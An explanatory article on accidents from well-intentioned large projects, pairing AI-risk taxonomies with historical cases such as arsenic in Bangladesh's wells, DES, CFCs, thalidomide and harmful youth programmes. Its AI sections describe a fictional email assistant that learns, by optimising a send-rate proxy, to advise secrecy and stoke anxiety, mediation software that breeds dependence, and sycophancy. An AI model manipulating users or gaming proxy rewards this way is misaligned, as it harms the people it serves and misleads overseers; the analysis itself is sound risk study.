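# How flaws in well-intentioned large projects go unnoticed until they cause harm

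## What counts as an accident from a well-intentioned large project?

A well-intentioned large project is one that its makers mean to benefit many people and expect to have a large effect without substantial harm. New medicines, water supply schemes, public health campaigns and software with hundreds of millions of users can all qualify. Some of these projects have harmed people on a large scale, often for years before anyone traced the harm to its source. Well-known cases include thalidomide, a sedative that damaged unborn children, and chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer. Both did the job their makers sold them for, but each had a flaw, meaning a property that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet.

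A usable definition of "accident" has to distinguish what the makers wanted from what they expected, as some researchers on the risks of AI have done explicitly. The everyday meaning, harm that nobody wanted, is too broad because it includes harm the makers expected. For example, a manufacturer that keeps selling a product it knows to be dangerous does not want its customers to fall ill.

### The "worse than expected" type

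Two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted the ways in which AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable for the harm. They borrowed their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and branch on one condition after another until every case has a place. At the root of Critch and Russell's tree, an AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a society. Five questions then sort the harm into six types:

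1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the type is "bigger than expected".
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the type is "worse than expected".
4. Do they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, the type is wilful indifference.
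5. Are they mainly acting for a state? If not, the type is criminal weaponisation; if so, state weaponisation.

The third question identifies accidents from well-intentioned large projects, in which one group is accountable, expects to change society, and does not expect to do substantial harm.

The "flash crash" of 2010 belongs to a neighbouring type. Trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and no single firm had built the system that failed. Another type is "bigger than expected", for which Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. After a successful six-month trial, it spreads as a free download until more than half of all people in their twenties use it regularly. The trial never recruited whole groups of friends, so the developers had not seen what happens when everyone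 in a group gets the same advice to step back from whatever is stressing them. The friends take the advice far more seriously than the trial users did, and many of them quit college or their jobs together. In an example of a third type, wilful indifference, staff at a company complain that nobody checks whether its product benefits users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.

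Critch and Russell admit that exhaustiveness is a weak virtue in a classification, since sorting harms by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive. They defend their own questions by arguing that the answers show where new risks may emerge and which policies might help. But their classification depends on a state of mind, and people in a large company can have different expectations. An engineer may fear a harm that a director has never considered.

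Their main example of the "worse than expected" type is also fictional. A technology company with over a billion users adds a feature to its email service that drafts whole replies. Users struggle to see the reasoning behind the drafts, so the company adds a private note to explain each one. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the tool drafts a reply accepting but asking to come at nine. The note contains a reminder that plans with Kevin run until 8:30 and advice not to mention this to Julia, who might be jealous or offended. The company trains the tool on positive feedback, and sending a draft counts as positive feedback. Users send more drafts when the note makes them nervous, because they feel the tool is supporting them through something tricky. Over time, training therefore favours notes that advise secrecy and warn of offence. People grow anxious about writing to each other,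 frank messages become rare, and everyone takes offence more easily. People take years to notice the pattern.

The share of drafts that users send is a proxy measure, a quantity measured in place of the benefit or harm that matters. It is a reasonable proxy because people tend to send good drafts. But the share rises both when the replies get better and when users get more nervous. The creators in the story can't tell from the feedback data which of these caused a rise, and nobody measures anxiety. They later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. Even that question would have missed some of the harm, because people who never used the tool still have to correspond with people who do.

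Critch and Russell use the word "racketeering" for what happens when a system that is rewarded in training for being used starts to create the problems that make people use it. In their second story, governments negotiate treaties with the help of AI mediation software. The software resolves one short-term dispute after another to the satisfaction of the staff involved, but the agreements keep getting more complex and the governments more dependent on the software. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. Both stories are invented, so they show that the mechanism is coherent but give no evidence of how often it operates.

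### Unanticipated, unintended and self-defeating results

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. The simplest is ignorance, since nobody can anticipate everything. Another is error, which includes faulty analysis and the habit of repeating what worked before even though conditions have changed. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they neglect later ones, or feel bound by their basic values to act in a certain way, whatever the long-term results. Finally, a prediction can turn out false because people who fear the predicted outcome act early and prevent it.

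Ignorance and error fit the email company well. Immediate interest is harder to place. Managers who are pleased with rising use and never look further do not expect harm, so they count as well-intentioned under Critch and Russell's third question. Yet they are partly responsible for not knowing. Such cases lie on the boundary between accident and indifference, and settling them requires evidence about what the makers could easily have found out, as well as a definition.

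Merton's choice of "unanticipated" over "unintended" is useful because a maker can foresee a harm, prefer to avoid it, and go ahead anyway. That harm is unintended but anticipated, and in Critch and Russell's tree it counts as wilful indifference. Later writers, and eventually Merton himself, used the two words interchangeably, so the distinction was lost in much of the discussion.

It also matters whether a harm defeats the project's aim. An irrigation scheme may spread schistosomiasis, a disease that people catch from parasites in fresh water, but this is a side effect because the crops still grow. The same scheme can also leave salt in the soil until yields fall, which defeats the purpose of irrigating. The social critic Ivan Illich argued in the 1970s that technological development as a whole can defeat its own purpose in this way once it passes a certain threshold. He called this "counterproductivity",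 according to the encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences*.

Harm to a project's own aim and harm elsewhere have to be detected in different ways. People who track harvests will sooner or later see a falling yield, though they may blame the weather. Harvest figures don't show a parasite in the canals, so somebody has to look for it separately. The fictional mediation software defeats its own aim. The email tool does some of both, since its users find correspondence harder than before and many people become distrustful in general.

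### Mistakes, accidents and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by safety researchers at Google DeepMind, divides the risks differently, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user sets out to do harm. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. A harmful output is a mistake if the AI system did not "know" that the output would lead to consequences the developer never intended, and misalignment if it did.

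This definition uses "know" in a technical and very broad sense. Shah and colleagues call a reason for a harm intrinsic when the factor behind it is present in the AI system or its training process, so that the system could in principle predict the harm. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small model that reads the system's internal activations, to detect it. A reason is extrinsic when it lies in the surroundings and the system had no information about it. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not told the AI. They also require that a mistake come from a fairly short run of outputs, so that the wider social setting stays roughly constant.

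By this test, the email tool did not make a mistake. Its training caused the harm by rewarding any draft that a user sent. Shah and colleagues discuss a close parallel, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI assistants to echo their users' opinions. They class it as misalignment and suggest it may arise because human raters gave better feedback to answers that matched their own views. Nobody at the email company designed a feature to make people anxious, either. The tool learned to do it over years and millions of messages, far more than a short run of outputs.

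So the same event is a "worse than expected" accident when classified by what the makers foresaw, and misalignment when classified by its cause. The two classifications are compatible, and Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap. But because of this difference in vocabulary, a reader who looks up "mistakes" in the AI safety literature will miss many of the accidents that well-meaning developers could cause.

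The choice of terms also affects priorities. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the scope of their paper because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary. They define severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole, which they call a very high bar. Their argument therefore gives little reassurance about smaller accidents, and none about harm from what a system learned in training. It does apply to a case closer to the chemical ones. If an AI system designs a new compound that proves destructive in a way the system could not have predicted, Shah and colleagues would generally count that as a mistake.

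*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) stays closer to ordinary usage. It defines an accident as an unintentional failure that causes harm even though the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. It treats accidents as a "risk amplifier" that makes every kind of harm more likely and more severe, rather than as a main category alongside misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The condition about reasonable practices makes this definition narrower than Critch and Russell's, which applies regardless of how careful the developers were. The condition also fits poorly with the paper's own list of causes, which includes inadequate testing, because a developer who tested inadequately has arguably not followed reasonable practice. Critch and Russell's definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require deciding who was careless.

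Grey and Segerie distinguish indifference from accidents, and their examples of indifference show how a project can move from accident to indifference. By their account, tobacco companies set out to make an enjoyable product, learned from internal research that it caused cancer, and kept marketing it for decades. Which label fits a project therefore depends on the date at which it is judged, and the date when its makers learned of the harm may itself be disputed.

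### How much of the AI risk literature concerns unintended harm

Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns unintended harm. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and coded the cause of the 1,480 that were described in enough detail. They coded 35% as unintentional, meaning an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and another 35% as intentional. The intent was unclear for the rest. They found that 62% of the risks arise after deployment, once people are using the trained model, and 13% arise before it. The other 25% span both phases or have no clear timing.

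These shares reflect what people chose to discuss when writing risk frameworks. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so the figures cannot show that AI does more harm after release than before it. From the two percentages alone, the overlap between unintentional and post-deployment risks could be anything from zero to 35%. The category is also wider than Critch and Russell's "worse than expected" because it includes harms with no single responsible maker and harms from projects that nobody expected to matter. Under these definitions, a harm that a company foresaw and accepted would count as intentional because the outcome was expected.

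### Latency, detection lag and response lag

Accidents of this kind also differ in how long they go on. Three spans of time make them comparable:

- **Latency** is the time from a person's exposure to the harm that results.
- **Detection lag** is the time from the first harm to its recognition as an effect of the project.
- **Response lag** is the time from recognition to effective action.

Here is an invented example of how the spans add up. Suppose a product gains a million new users a year, its latency is always two years, the detection lag is five years and the response lag is three. Two million people have used the product by the time it first harms anyone, seven million by the time somebody recognises the harm, and ten million by the time the authorities take it off the market. The last users to start will fall ill two years after the withdrawal, in year twelve. Even if the flaw affects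 only one user in a thousand, it will harm 10,000 people, although only one case was visible at the time of the first injury.

The spans also have different remedies. Latency depends on how the harm occurs, and diligence does not shorten it. Thalidomide's latency could be no longer than a pregnancy, while many cancers take decades to appear. Detection lag depends on whether anyone is measuring the right thing in the right people. Response lag depends on money, law and how far others accept the evidence. In the email story, the latency is vague because the anxiety builds gradually, the detection lag lasts years, and Critch and Russell end the story before any response.

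Long lags lead to what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. As Grey and Segerie describe it, people can change a new technology fairly easily but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. Once the effects are plain, society often depends on the technology so heavily (known as entrenchment) that any change is difficult, costly and disruptive.

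## How did beneficial drugs, chemicals and wells come to harm people?

The tube wells of Bangladesh show how this dilemma arises. By the time anyone confirmed arsenic in the water, people had sunk millions of wells and were drinking from them every day. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug given to prevent miscarriage, and chlorofluorocarbons also spread widely before their harm was discovered. Thalidomide left the market much sooner. Each flaw stayed hidden for a different reason, which explains much of the difference in timing.

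### Tube wells and arsenic in Bangladesh

Many infants and children in Bangladesh fell ill or died from bacteria in the ponds and other surface water they drank. Tube wells avoid these bacteria by drawing on groundwater. Each well is a pipe 5 cm wide, usually less than 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. In the 1970s UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, worked with the country's Department of Public Health Engineering to install them. Private suppliers took over much of the work in the 1980s and put in millions more.

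The groundwater contained natural arsenic, and nobody tested for it. Smith, Lingas and Rahman explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (2000) that the standard tests omitted arsenic because it was not then a recognised problem in water supplies. A well could pass all these tests and still poison the people who used it. The water looked clear, so they had no reason to suspect it.

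The first warning about Bangladesh's wells came from India, where K.C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified skin damage from arsenic in patients from the state of West Bengal in 1983. They had patches of altered pigment on the chest and limbs, and hard growths called keratoses on their palms and soles. After other causes were ruled out, tests of the patients' water, most of which came from tube wells, confirmed the diagnosis. By 1987 doctors had also seen several patients from Bangladesh, but no one confirmed arsenic in wells there until 1993.

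In 1998 the British Geological Survey took 2,022 water samples in 41 districts. Arsenic exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre in 35% of the samples, and the surveyors estimated that about 21 million people were drinking water above that limit. The estimate roughly doubles under the World Health Organization's stricter limit of 10 micrograms. An upper estimate of 77 million matches the whole population of the affected districts, and Smith and colleagues caution that not all of those people drank contaminated water. The share of tested wells above the national limit also varied sharply between villages. It was 29% in one and about 91% in another, so good results in one village were little evidence that wells in the next were safe.

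The programme's own measure of success did not reflect this. In 1997, four years after the confirmation, UNICEF reported that it had passed its goal of giving 80% of the population access to "safe" drinking water. The figure included people with access to tube wells, ring wells and taps. It used the type of source as a proxy for water quality, which had worked reasonably well while bacteria were the only concern.

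The number of people found to be sick depended heavily on how closely doctors looked. A survey of 200 villages with contaminated wells found arsenic lesions in 1,802 of 469,424 people, or 0.4%. During the same period, a more detailed study of four such villages found lesions in 430 of 1,481 adults, or 29%. The smaller study left out children and may have covered worse-hit villages, but such a wide gap suggests the larger survey missed many cases.

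Most of the harm was still to come when Smith and colleagues wrote. Keratoses typically appear about ten years after a person starts drinking arsenic-contaminated water, and cancers take more than twenty. Many wells were between five and twenty years old, so Smith and colleagues took little comfort from the small number of skin cancers so far. Studies in other countries suggested that one in ten people who drink water with 500 micrograms of arsenic per litre over the long term may die of cancers caused by the arsenic.

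People needed only water without arsenic, but providing it was difficult because three-quarters of the wells were privately owned, the country relied on foreign aid, and closing a well could force a family to go back to drinking pond water. Smith first advised the World Health Organization on the problem in 1997. Three years later, the emergency team had reached only a few hundred villages. Smith and colleagues argue that the authorities lost time by waiting for complete surveys and long-term plans. They don't estimate how many deaths from infection the wells prevented, so their figures don't show whether the wells did more good than harm.

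### DES and the daughters of the women who took it

DES is a synthetic oestrogen, a drug that acts like one of the main female sex hormones. The British chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made it in 1938. It was cheap and unpatented, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names. Doctors used it for conditions including menopausal symptoms and prostate cancer. From the 1940s they also gave it to pregnant women, because they believed that a fall in oestrogen caused miscarriage. Ibarreta and Swan point out in *The DES story* that miscarriage is now known to cause the fall. Their history is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on hazards recognised late.

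The early evidence for DES came from doctors who believed in it. In *Diethylstilbestrol in the prevention and treatment of complications of pregnancy* (1948), Olive Watkins Smith analysed case reports on 632 women who had taken the drug. She and her husband, George Smith, ran several such trials, all without a comparison group. Many threatened pregnancies continue without treatment, so a series of successful births could not show that DES had helped.

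In the early 1950s researchers compared DES with a placebo in two randomised trials. The larger, which William Dieckmann and colleagues published in 1953, found no significant difference between the two groups. Both teams concluded that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. Doctors kept prescribing it, and one advertisement recommended it for "all pregnancies". Two doctors who found it ineffective in 1952 complained that, because patients were reading about it in the popular press, it took "a courageous physician to refuse this medication".

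In 1978 Yvonne Brackbill and Heinz Berendes reanalysed Dieckmann's published trial data, using methods that had been available in 1953, and found that DES had raised the risk of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent. If they were right, DES belongs with the self-defeating projects as well as with those that do harm elsewhere. Unlike the wells, its use in pregnancy brought no benefit to offset the harm.

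The use of DES in pregnancy ended because of a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw several young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Doctors knew the disease in older women, but "none of us had heard of it in young people", the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. Herbst and his colleagues ran a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. They compared what the mothers of eight patients aged 15 to 22 and of 32 matched controls had taken during pregnancy. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the controls' mothers had.

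There were only eight cases, but the contrast between patients and controls was extreme. Each patient had four controls. In seven of the sets, only one of the five mothers had taken the drug, and each time it was the patient's mother. By chance, this would happen about one time in five in a single set, so the probability of it happening in all seven is (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. A second case-control study supported the finding within months.

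Ibarreta and Swan attribute the discovery largely to luck. The cancer struck fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters, but the first seven patients came to one hospital, in a place where the Smiths' work had made DES unusually popular. If the patients had gone to several hospitals, doctors at each one would probably have seen an isolated oddity. Once researchers examined other exposed daughters, they found much more common damage, including malformations of the womb and higher risks of miscarriage, premature birth and pregnancy outside the womb. Ibarreta and Swan doubt that anyone would have traced these problems to DES without the cancer, which is plausible because detecting some of the changes takes a special examination.

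Dodds, one of the drug's makers, wrote in 1965 that nobody had run long-term toxicity tests on DES, and that he was thankful it had proved so harmless. Animal studies had linked it to cancer since 1938, but most doctors disregarded them.

Herbst's study came out in April 1971, and in November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors against using DES in pregnancy. The Dutch health ministry followed in 1974 and the French authorities in 1977, and there are reports of use in Spain as late as 1983. The FDA acted within seven months of learning that the drug caused cancer, but doctors had kept prescribing it for almost two decades after there was good evidence that it did not work. Estimates of how many American women took it in pregnancy range from two to six million.

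### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Early refrigerants could burn, corrode metal or poison people, sometimes fatally. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed to solve all these problems. Thomas Midgley, the American chemist who introduced them after working on leaded petrol, inhaled the gas before an audience and used it to blow out a candle. This showed that CFCs would neither burn nor poison someone nearby, the dangers people feared from a refrigerant.

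According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the CFC brand Freon had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC-powered aerosol cans had reached 2.3 billion. By the early 1970s, the world was releasing more than 700,000 tonnes a year of the two most common CFCs, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* by NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency.

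In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to work out where all this gas went. They could find nothing in the lower atmosphere that removed it. CFCs barely dissolve in water, hardly react with anything and do not absorb the sunlight that reaches low altitudes. They therefore drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 km, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

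Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another. One atom can do this many times before it ends up in a less reactive compound. The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the ozone layer intact.

Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Even if releases stayed constant, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. They also warned that any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after people first observed it. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, but other uses continued.

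In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the first clear sign of severe ozone loss. Springtime ozone had fallen steeply over their station at Halley, a place few people were watching. In October 1983 the reading had dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time. At ordinary surface pressure, 200 Dobson units is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 2 mm thick.

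According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, NASA's software flagged satellite readings of the ozone hole as doubtful. This account contradicts the popular story that the software threw the readings away. The software flagged any value below 180 units because nobody had ever observed one below 200 and the instrument had no calibration for such low levels. In 1984 the team that processed the data noticed a surge of flagged readings for October 1983 and checked them against figures from the South Pole station, which showed a normal level of about 300. The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had read the wrong channels on their instrument. By December 1984 the satellite team still trusted its own data enough to submit a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's group published first.

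Farman's recollection was less favorable to NASA. In an interview that a reader quoted beneath the RealClimate post, he said NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking at it. The conference summary supports NASA's version for late 1984, but it does not explain why the October 1983 data were not processed until August 1984. The RealClimate post blames poor communication between research groups, and its author thinks somebody else would soon have found the hole if Farman had not.

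Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical but had not foreseen an ozone hole over Antarctica. Their calculation covered reactions between gases, and they noted that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles. The hole turned out to depend on reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds, as Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986. An airborne expedition in 1987 provided the decisive evidence of chlorine's role.

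Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals, in September 1987. According to course material from the Open University, they did so before there was evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and some negotiators claim that the hole had little influence on them. If so, the 1974 theory did more to bring about the treaty than the measurements of the hole did. In 1989 ministers accepted the need for a complete phase-out.

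In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" and thought the problem might end with nobody dead or harmed. But in 2001 the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years, as children who had grown up under a thinner ozone layer got older. Skin cancer develops so slowly that Farman could not have counted these cases when he wrote. CFCs last so long that the amount in the air kept rising for a time after releases fell.

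### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could kill in overdose, and thalidomide seemed far safer because laboratory rodents survived very large doses. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries.

The safety tests for thalidomide had not covered pregnancy. Taken early in pregnancy, the drug can stop the limbs from forming properly, and many affected babies were born with hands or feet attached close to the trunk. Tests on pregnant rats or mice might still have missed this, since both species are much less sensitive to the effect than humans. The usual estimate is that the drug harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth.

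In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told Grünenthal that he suspected its drug thalidomide was causing malformations in babies. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany before the end of the month, and the British distributor withdrew it a few days later. In December William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, reported in *The Lancet* that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe malformations, while the usual rate for malformations of all kinds was about 1.5%. Sales continued in Canada until March 1962, and Japan did not order a recall until September.

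Doctors recognized the harm from thalidomide within about four years of its launch, but DES had been used in pregnancy for more than twenty years before they recognized its harm. One reason is that thalidomide's injuries were visible at birth, at most about eight months after the mother took the tablets, when she might still remember them and her doctor might still have the prescription. The injuries were also so rare otherwise that a few cases in one maternity ward alarmed the staff, who routinely saw every newborn. Doctors would have had none of these advantages with a drug that raised the rate of a common illness twenty years later.

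But the process was fast only by comparison. The first child known to have been injured was born in December 1956, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had been given samples before the launch. Lenz's warning came nearly five years later. About as much time passed between the first Boston cancer patients and Herbst's study, so most of the difference between the two drugs was in how long the harm took to appear.

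The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug without more safety data, even before anyone had publicly linked it to birth defects. Reports that it damaged nerves in adults strengthened her doubts. The disaster led scientists to give up the idea that the placenta reliably protects the fetus, yet American doctors continued to give DES to pregnant women for another ten years. Babies exposed to DES usually looked healthy at birth, which is why Ibarreta and Swan warn against treating the absence of visible defects as proof of safety.

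### The lags compared

The dates in the table depend on which harm one counts. For DES, they refer to the cancer. Some of the malformations were present before birth, so their latency was months and their detection lag was more than twenty years. The CFC case fits the scheme least well, because Molina and Rowland predicted the harm before anyone observed it. Its detection lag starts from the steep ozone decline at Halley, which Farman dated to about five years before his report. The response lag ends with the first effective official action, although people continued to be harmed afterwards in all four cases.

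| Project | Latency | Detection lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube wells | About 10 years for keratoses; more than 20 for cancers | At least 6 years (patients from Bangladesh by 1987; wells confirmed in 1993) | More than 7 years; most wells still untested in 2000 |
| DES | 15 to 22 years in the first eight cancer patients | About 5 years (1966 to 1971) | 7 months in the United States; up to 12 years in parts of Europe |
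| CFCs | Years for the gas to reach the ozone layer; decades more for skin cancer | About 5 years for the Antarctic loss, which followed the 1974 prediction | 2 years from the 1985 report to the Montreal Protocol; 13 from the prediction |
| Thalidomide | Up to about 8 months | Almost 5 years (December 1956 to November 1961) | Under a month in West Germany; about 10 months in Japan |

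## How have social programmes harmed the people they were meant to help?

A chemist could have found the arsenic in Bangladesh's tube wells by testing one sample for it, but no laboratory test can show what counselling, a prison visit or advice to parents does. Researchers have to follow the people who went through the programme and judge how they would have fared without it, which usually takes a comparison group. Several programmes that looked helpful to participants and staff looked useless or harmful once researchers compared participants with such a group.

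### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, wanted to stop boys from becoming criminals. In a study of men from a Massachusetts reformatory, 80% had reoffended after 5 to 15 years, and Cabot concluded that help had to come before the first offence. He proposed "directed friendship", in which a paid counsellor would be a good influence on a boy over several years. In the radio programme *When Helping Hurts*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whose mother later directed the study of this approach, says Cabot was convinced that it worked but had no evidence.

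The test that Cabot set up in 1935 was the first randomised experiment in criminology. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff psychologists rated 650 boys from poor districts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and discipline at home. They used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor, and the other got no special services. About half the boys were not considered difficult. Cabot's team included them so that taking part would not mark a boy as a troublemaker.

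The programme began in 1939, when the boys were aged 5 to 13. Counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their parents. Wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and end the programme in 1945.

At first the counselling seemed to have had no effect. By 1948, 96 of the counselled boys and 92 of the uncounselled boys had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 counselled men and 95 uncounselled men had been convicted of a serious crime, although the counselled men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). Chance could explain each of these differences.

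In 1975 the criminologist Joan McCord began tracing the men again, when they were in their forties. She found that the counselled men were more likely to have died before 35, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have a stress-related condition such as high blood pressure. They had less prestigious jobs and liked their work less. Among men who had committed a crime, those counselled were more likely to have committed more than one. The counselled group did not do better on any outcome, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*.

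Many of the men nevertheless thought well of the programme, and their own assessments would suggest that it had helped them (McCord, 1978, *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*). They could remember a kind adult who took an interest in them, but they could not know how their lives would have gone without that adult. The counsellors had the same difficulty because they saw only the boys they were helping.

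The findings alarmed social workers, who were adopting individual counselling as a standard approach. McCord received hostile phone calls and people shouted at her in public, according to Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback, but her work in criminology could not be derailed*.

### Doubts about the thirty-year results

Some critics object to how McCord analysed the data. In 1978 she compared the two groups as a whole instead of comparing each man with his match, although 26 men were missing. If the missing men differed between the groups, the comparison was no longer fair. In 1981 she analysed 241 of the 253 matched pairs and again reported harm.

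The coin tosses may also have meant that the counselled boys started slightly worse off. Welsh and colleagues cite a later check of 20 characteristics, in which the comparison group had the better average on 19. The gaps were small, and many of the characteristics probably overlap, so 19 out of 20 overstates the imbalance. But small disadvantages in childhood could explain part of a modest difference in middle age.

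The result on repeat offending has another weakness, because it covers only men who had committed at least one crime. The coin toss made the full groups comparable, but it did not ensure this for the offenders within them. For example, if counselling kept some boys from ever offending, the remaining offenders would be a more hardened group, and a higher rate of repeat crime among them would not mean that counselling had made anyone worse.

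The evidence on early deaths is also weaker than it first appeared. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) compared 235 complete pairs. In 15 of them only the counselled man had died before 40, and in 13 only his match had. The counselled men's risk of dying before 40 was 1.15 times that of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 2.43. Welsh and colleagues concluded that the harm McCord observed had not persisted, but the interval is wide enough that counselling could have nearly halved the risk or more than doubled it. They also reported no age limit below 40, whereas McCord had found the difference in deaths before 35. By the end of 2017, 88% of the original 506 men were dead, so comparing total deaths could no longer reveal much.

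If the programme did cause harm, summer camp is the main suspected cause. McCord found that much of the harm was concentrated among boys whom counsellors had sent to camp, where they spent a lot of unsupervised time together and may have encouraged each other to misbehave. The coin toss doesn't rule out other explanations here either, because counsellors chose who went to camp and may have picked boys who were already heading for trouble.

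The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the counselling failed to help than that it did lasting damage. None of the follow-ups found a clear benefit from more than five years of attention from well-meaning adults. Even if every sign of harm was a statistical accident, the men's favourable opinions of the counselling would still be a poor guide to whether it had helped them.

### "Scared Straight" prison visits

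The evidence of harm is stronger for "Scared Straight" programmes because it comes from several separate studies. These programmes take teenagers who have broken the law, or seem likely to, into prisons to see what life inside is like and talk to adult inmates. The organisers hope the visits will deter the teenagers from crime.

*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) is a systematic review of prison visits meant to deter teenagers from crime. It covers nine studies from different parts of the United States, with 946 teenagers, almost all boys. Those who visited a prison were more likely to offend afterwards than similar teenagers who did not (pooled odds ratio 1.68, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58). Petrosino and colleagues concluded that the visits were worse than doing nothing.

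Odds are the number of people who offend divided by the number who do not. Suppose that 30 of every 100 teenagers who stay at home go on to offend, so their odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.68 gives odds of 0.72, which corresponds to 42 offenders in every 100 visitors. The confidence interval runs from 32 to 53 offenders, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but even the lower end is above the 30 offenders among those who stay at home.

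The same example helps explain why people kept running these programmes. If 42 of 100 visitors offend, 58 do not, and each of the 58 looks like a success. A 1999 documentary returned to teenagers who had appeared in an earlier film about the visits. According to MMUPERU's *Scared Straight programmes*, it presented the programme as a success because many of them had not gone on to offend. The documentary had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell how many would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Prison visits are also cheap, and it is easy to believe that fear deters crime. More than ten years after first publishing their review in 2002, Petrosino and colleagues were still urging the agencies that allowed such visits to evaluate them rigorously.

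McCord (2003), in *Cures that harm*, complained that many researchers never ask whether a programme had adverse effects. She also pointed out that there was no public database for checking whether a given type of programme met even minimum standards of benefit and safety.

### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Advice can do far more damage than a local programme because it reaches so many people. From the 1950s to the 1980s, many childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Front sleeping is now known to be a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby.

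The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of his bestselling *Baby and Child Care*, but on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head. Other authors repeated these arguments. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale vomit more often.

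An earlier warning came in 1944, when a pathologist in New York State noticed that many babies who died suddenly were lying face down. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) gives the share as 68%. The state's health department ran a short campaign against the position, but a paediatrician named Woolley disputed the idea that the babies had suffocated. He covered babies' faces and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell under a rubber sheet but not under blankets. He also objected that the theory made parents feel guilty. His experiment counted against suffocation as the explanation, but it left open whether sleeping face down was dangerous for some other reason.

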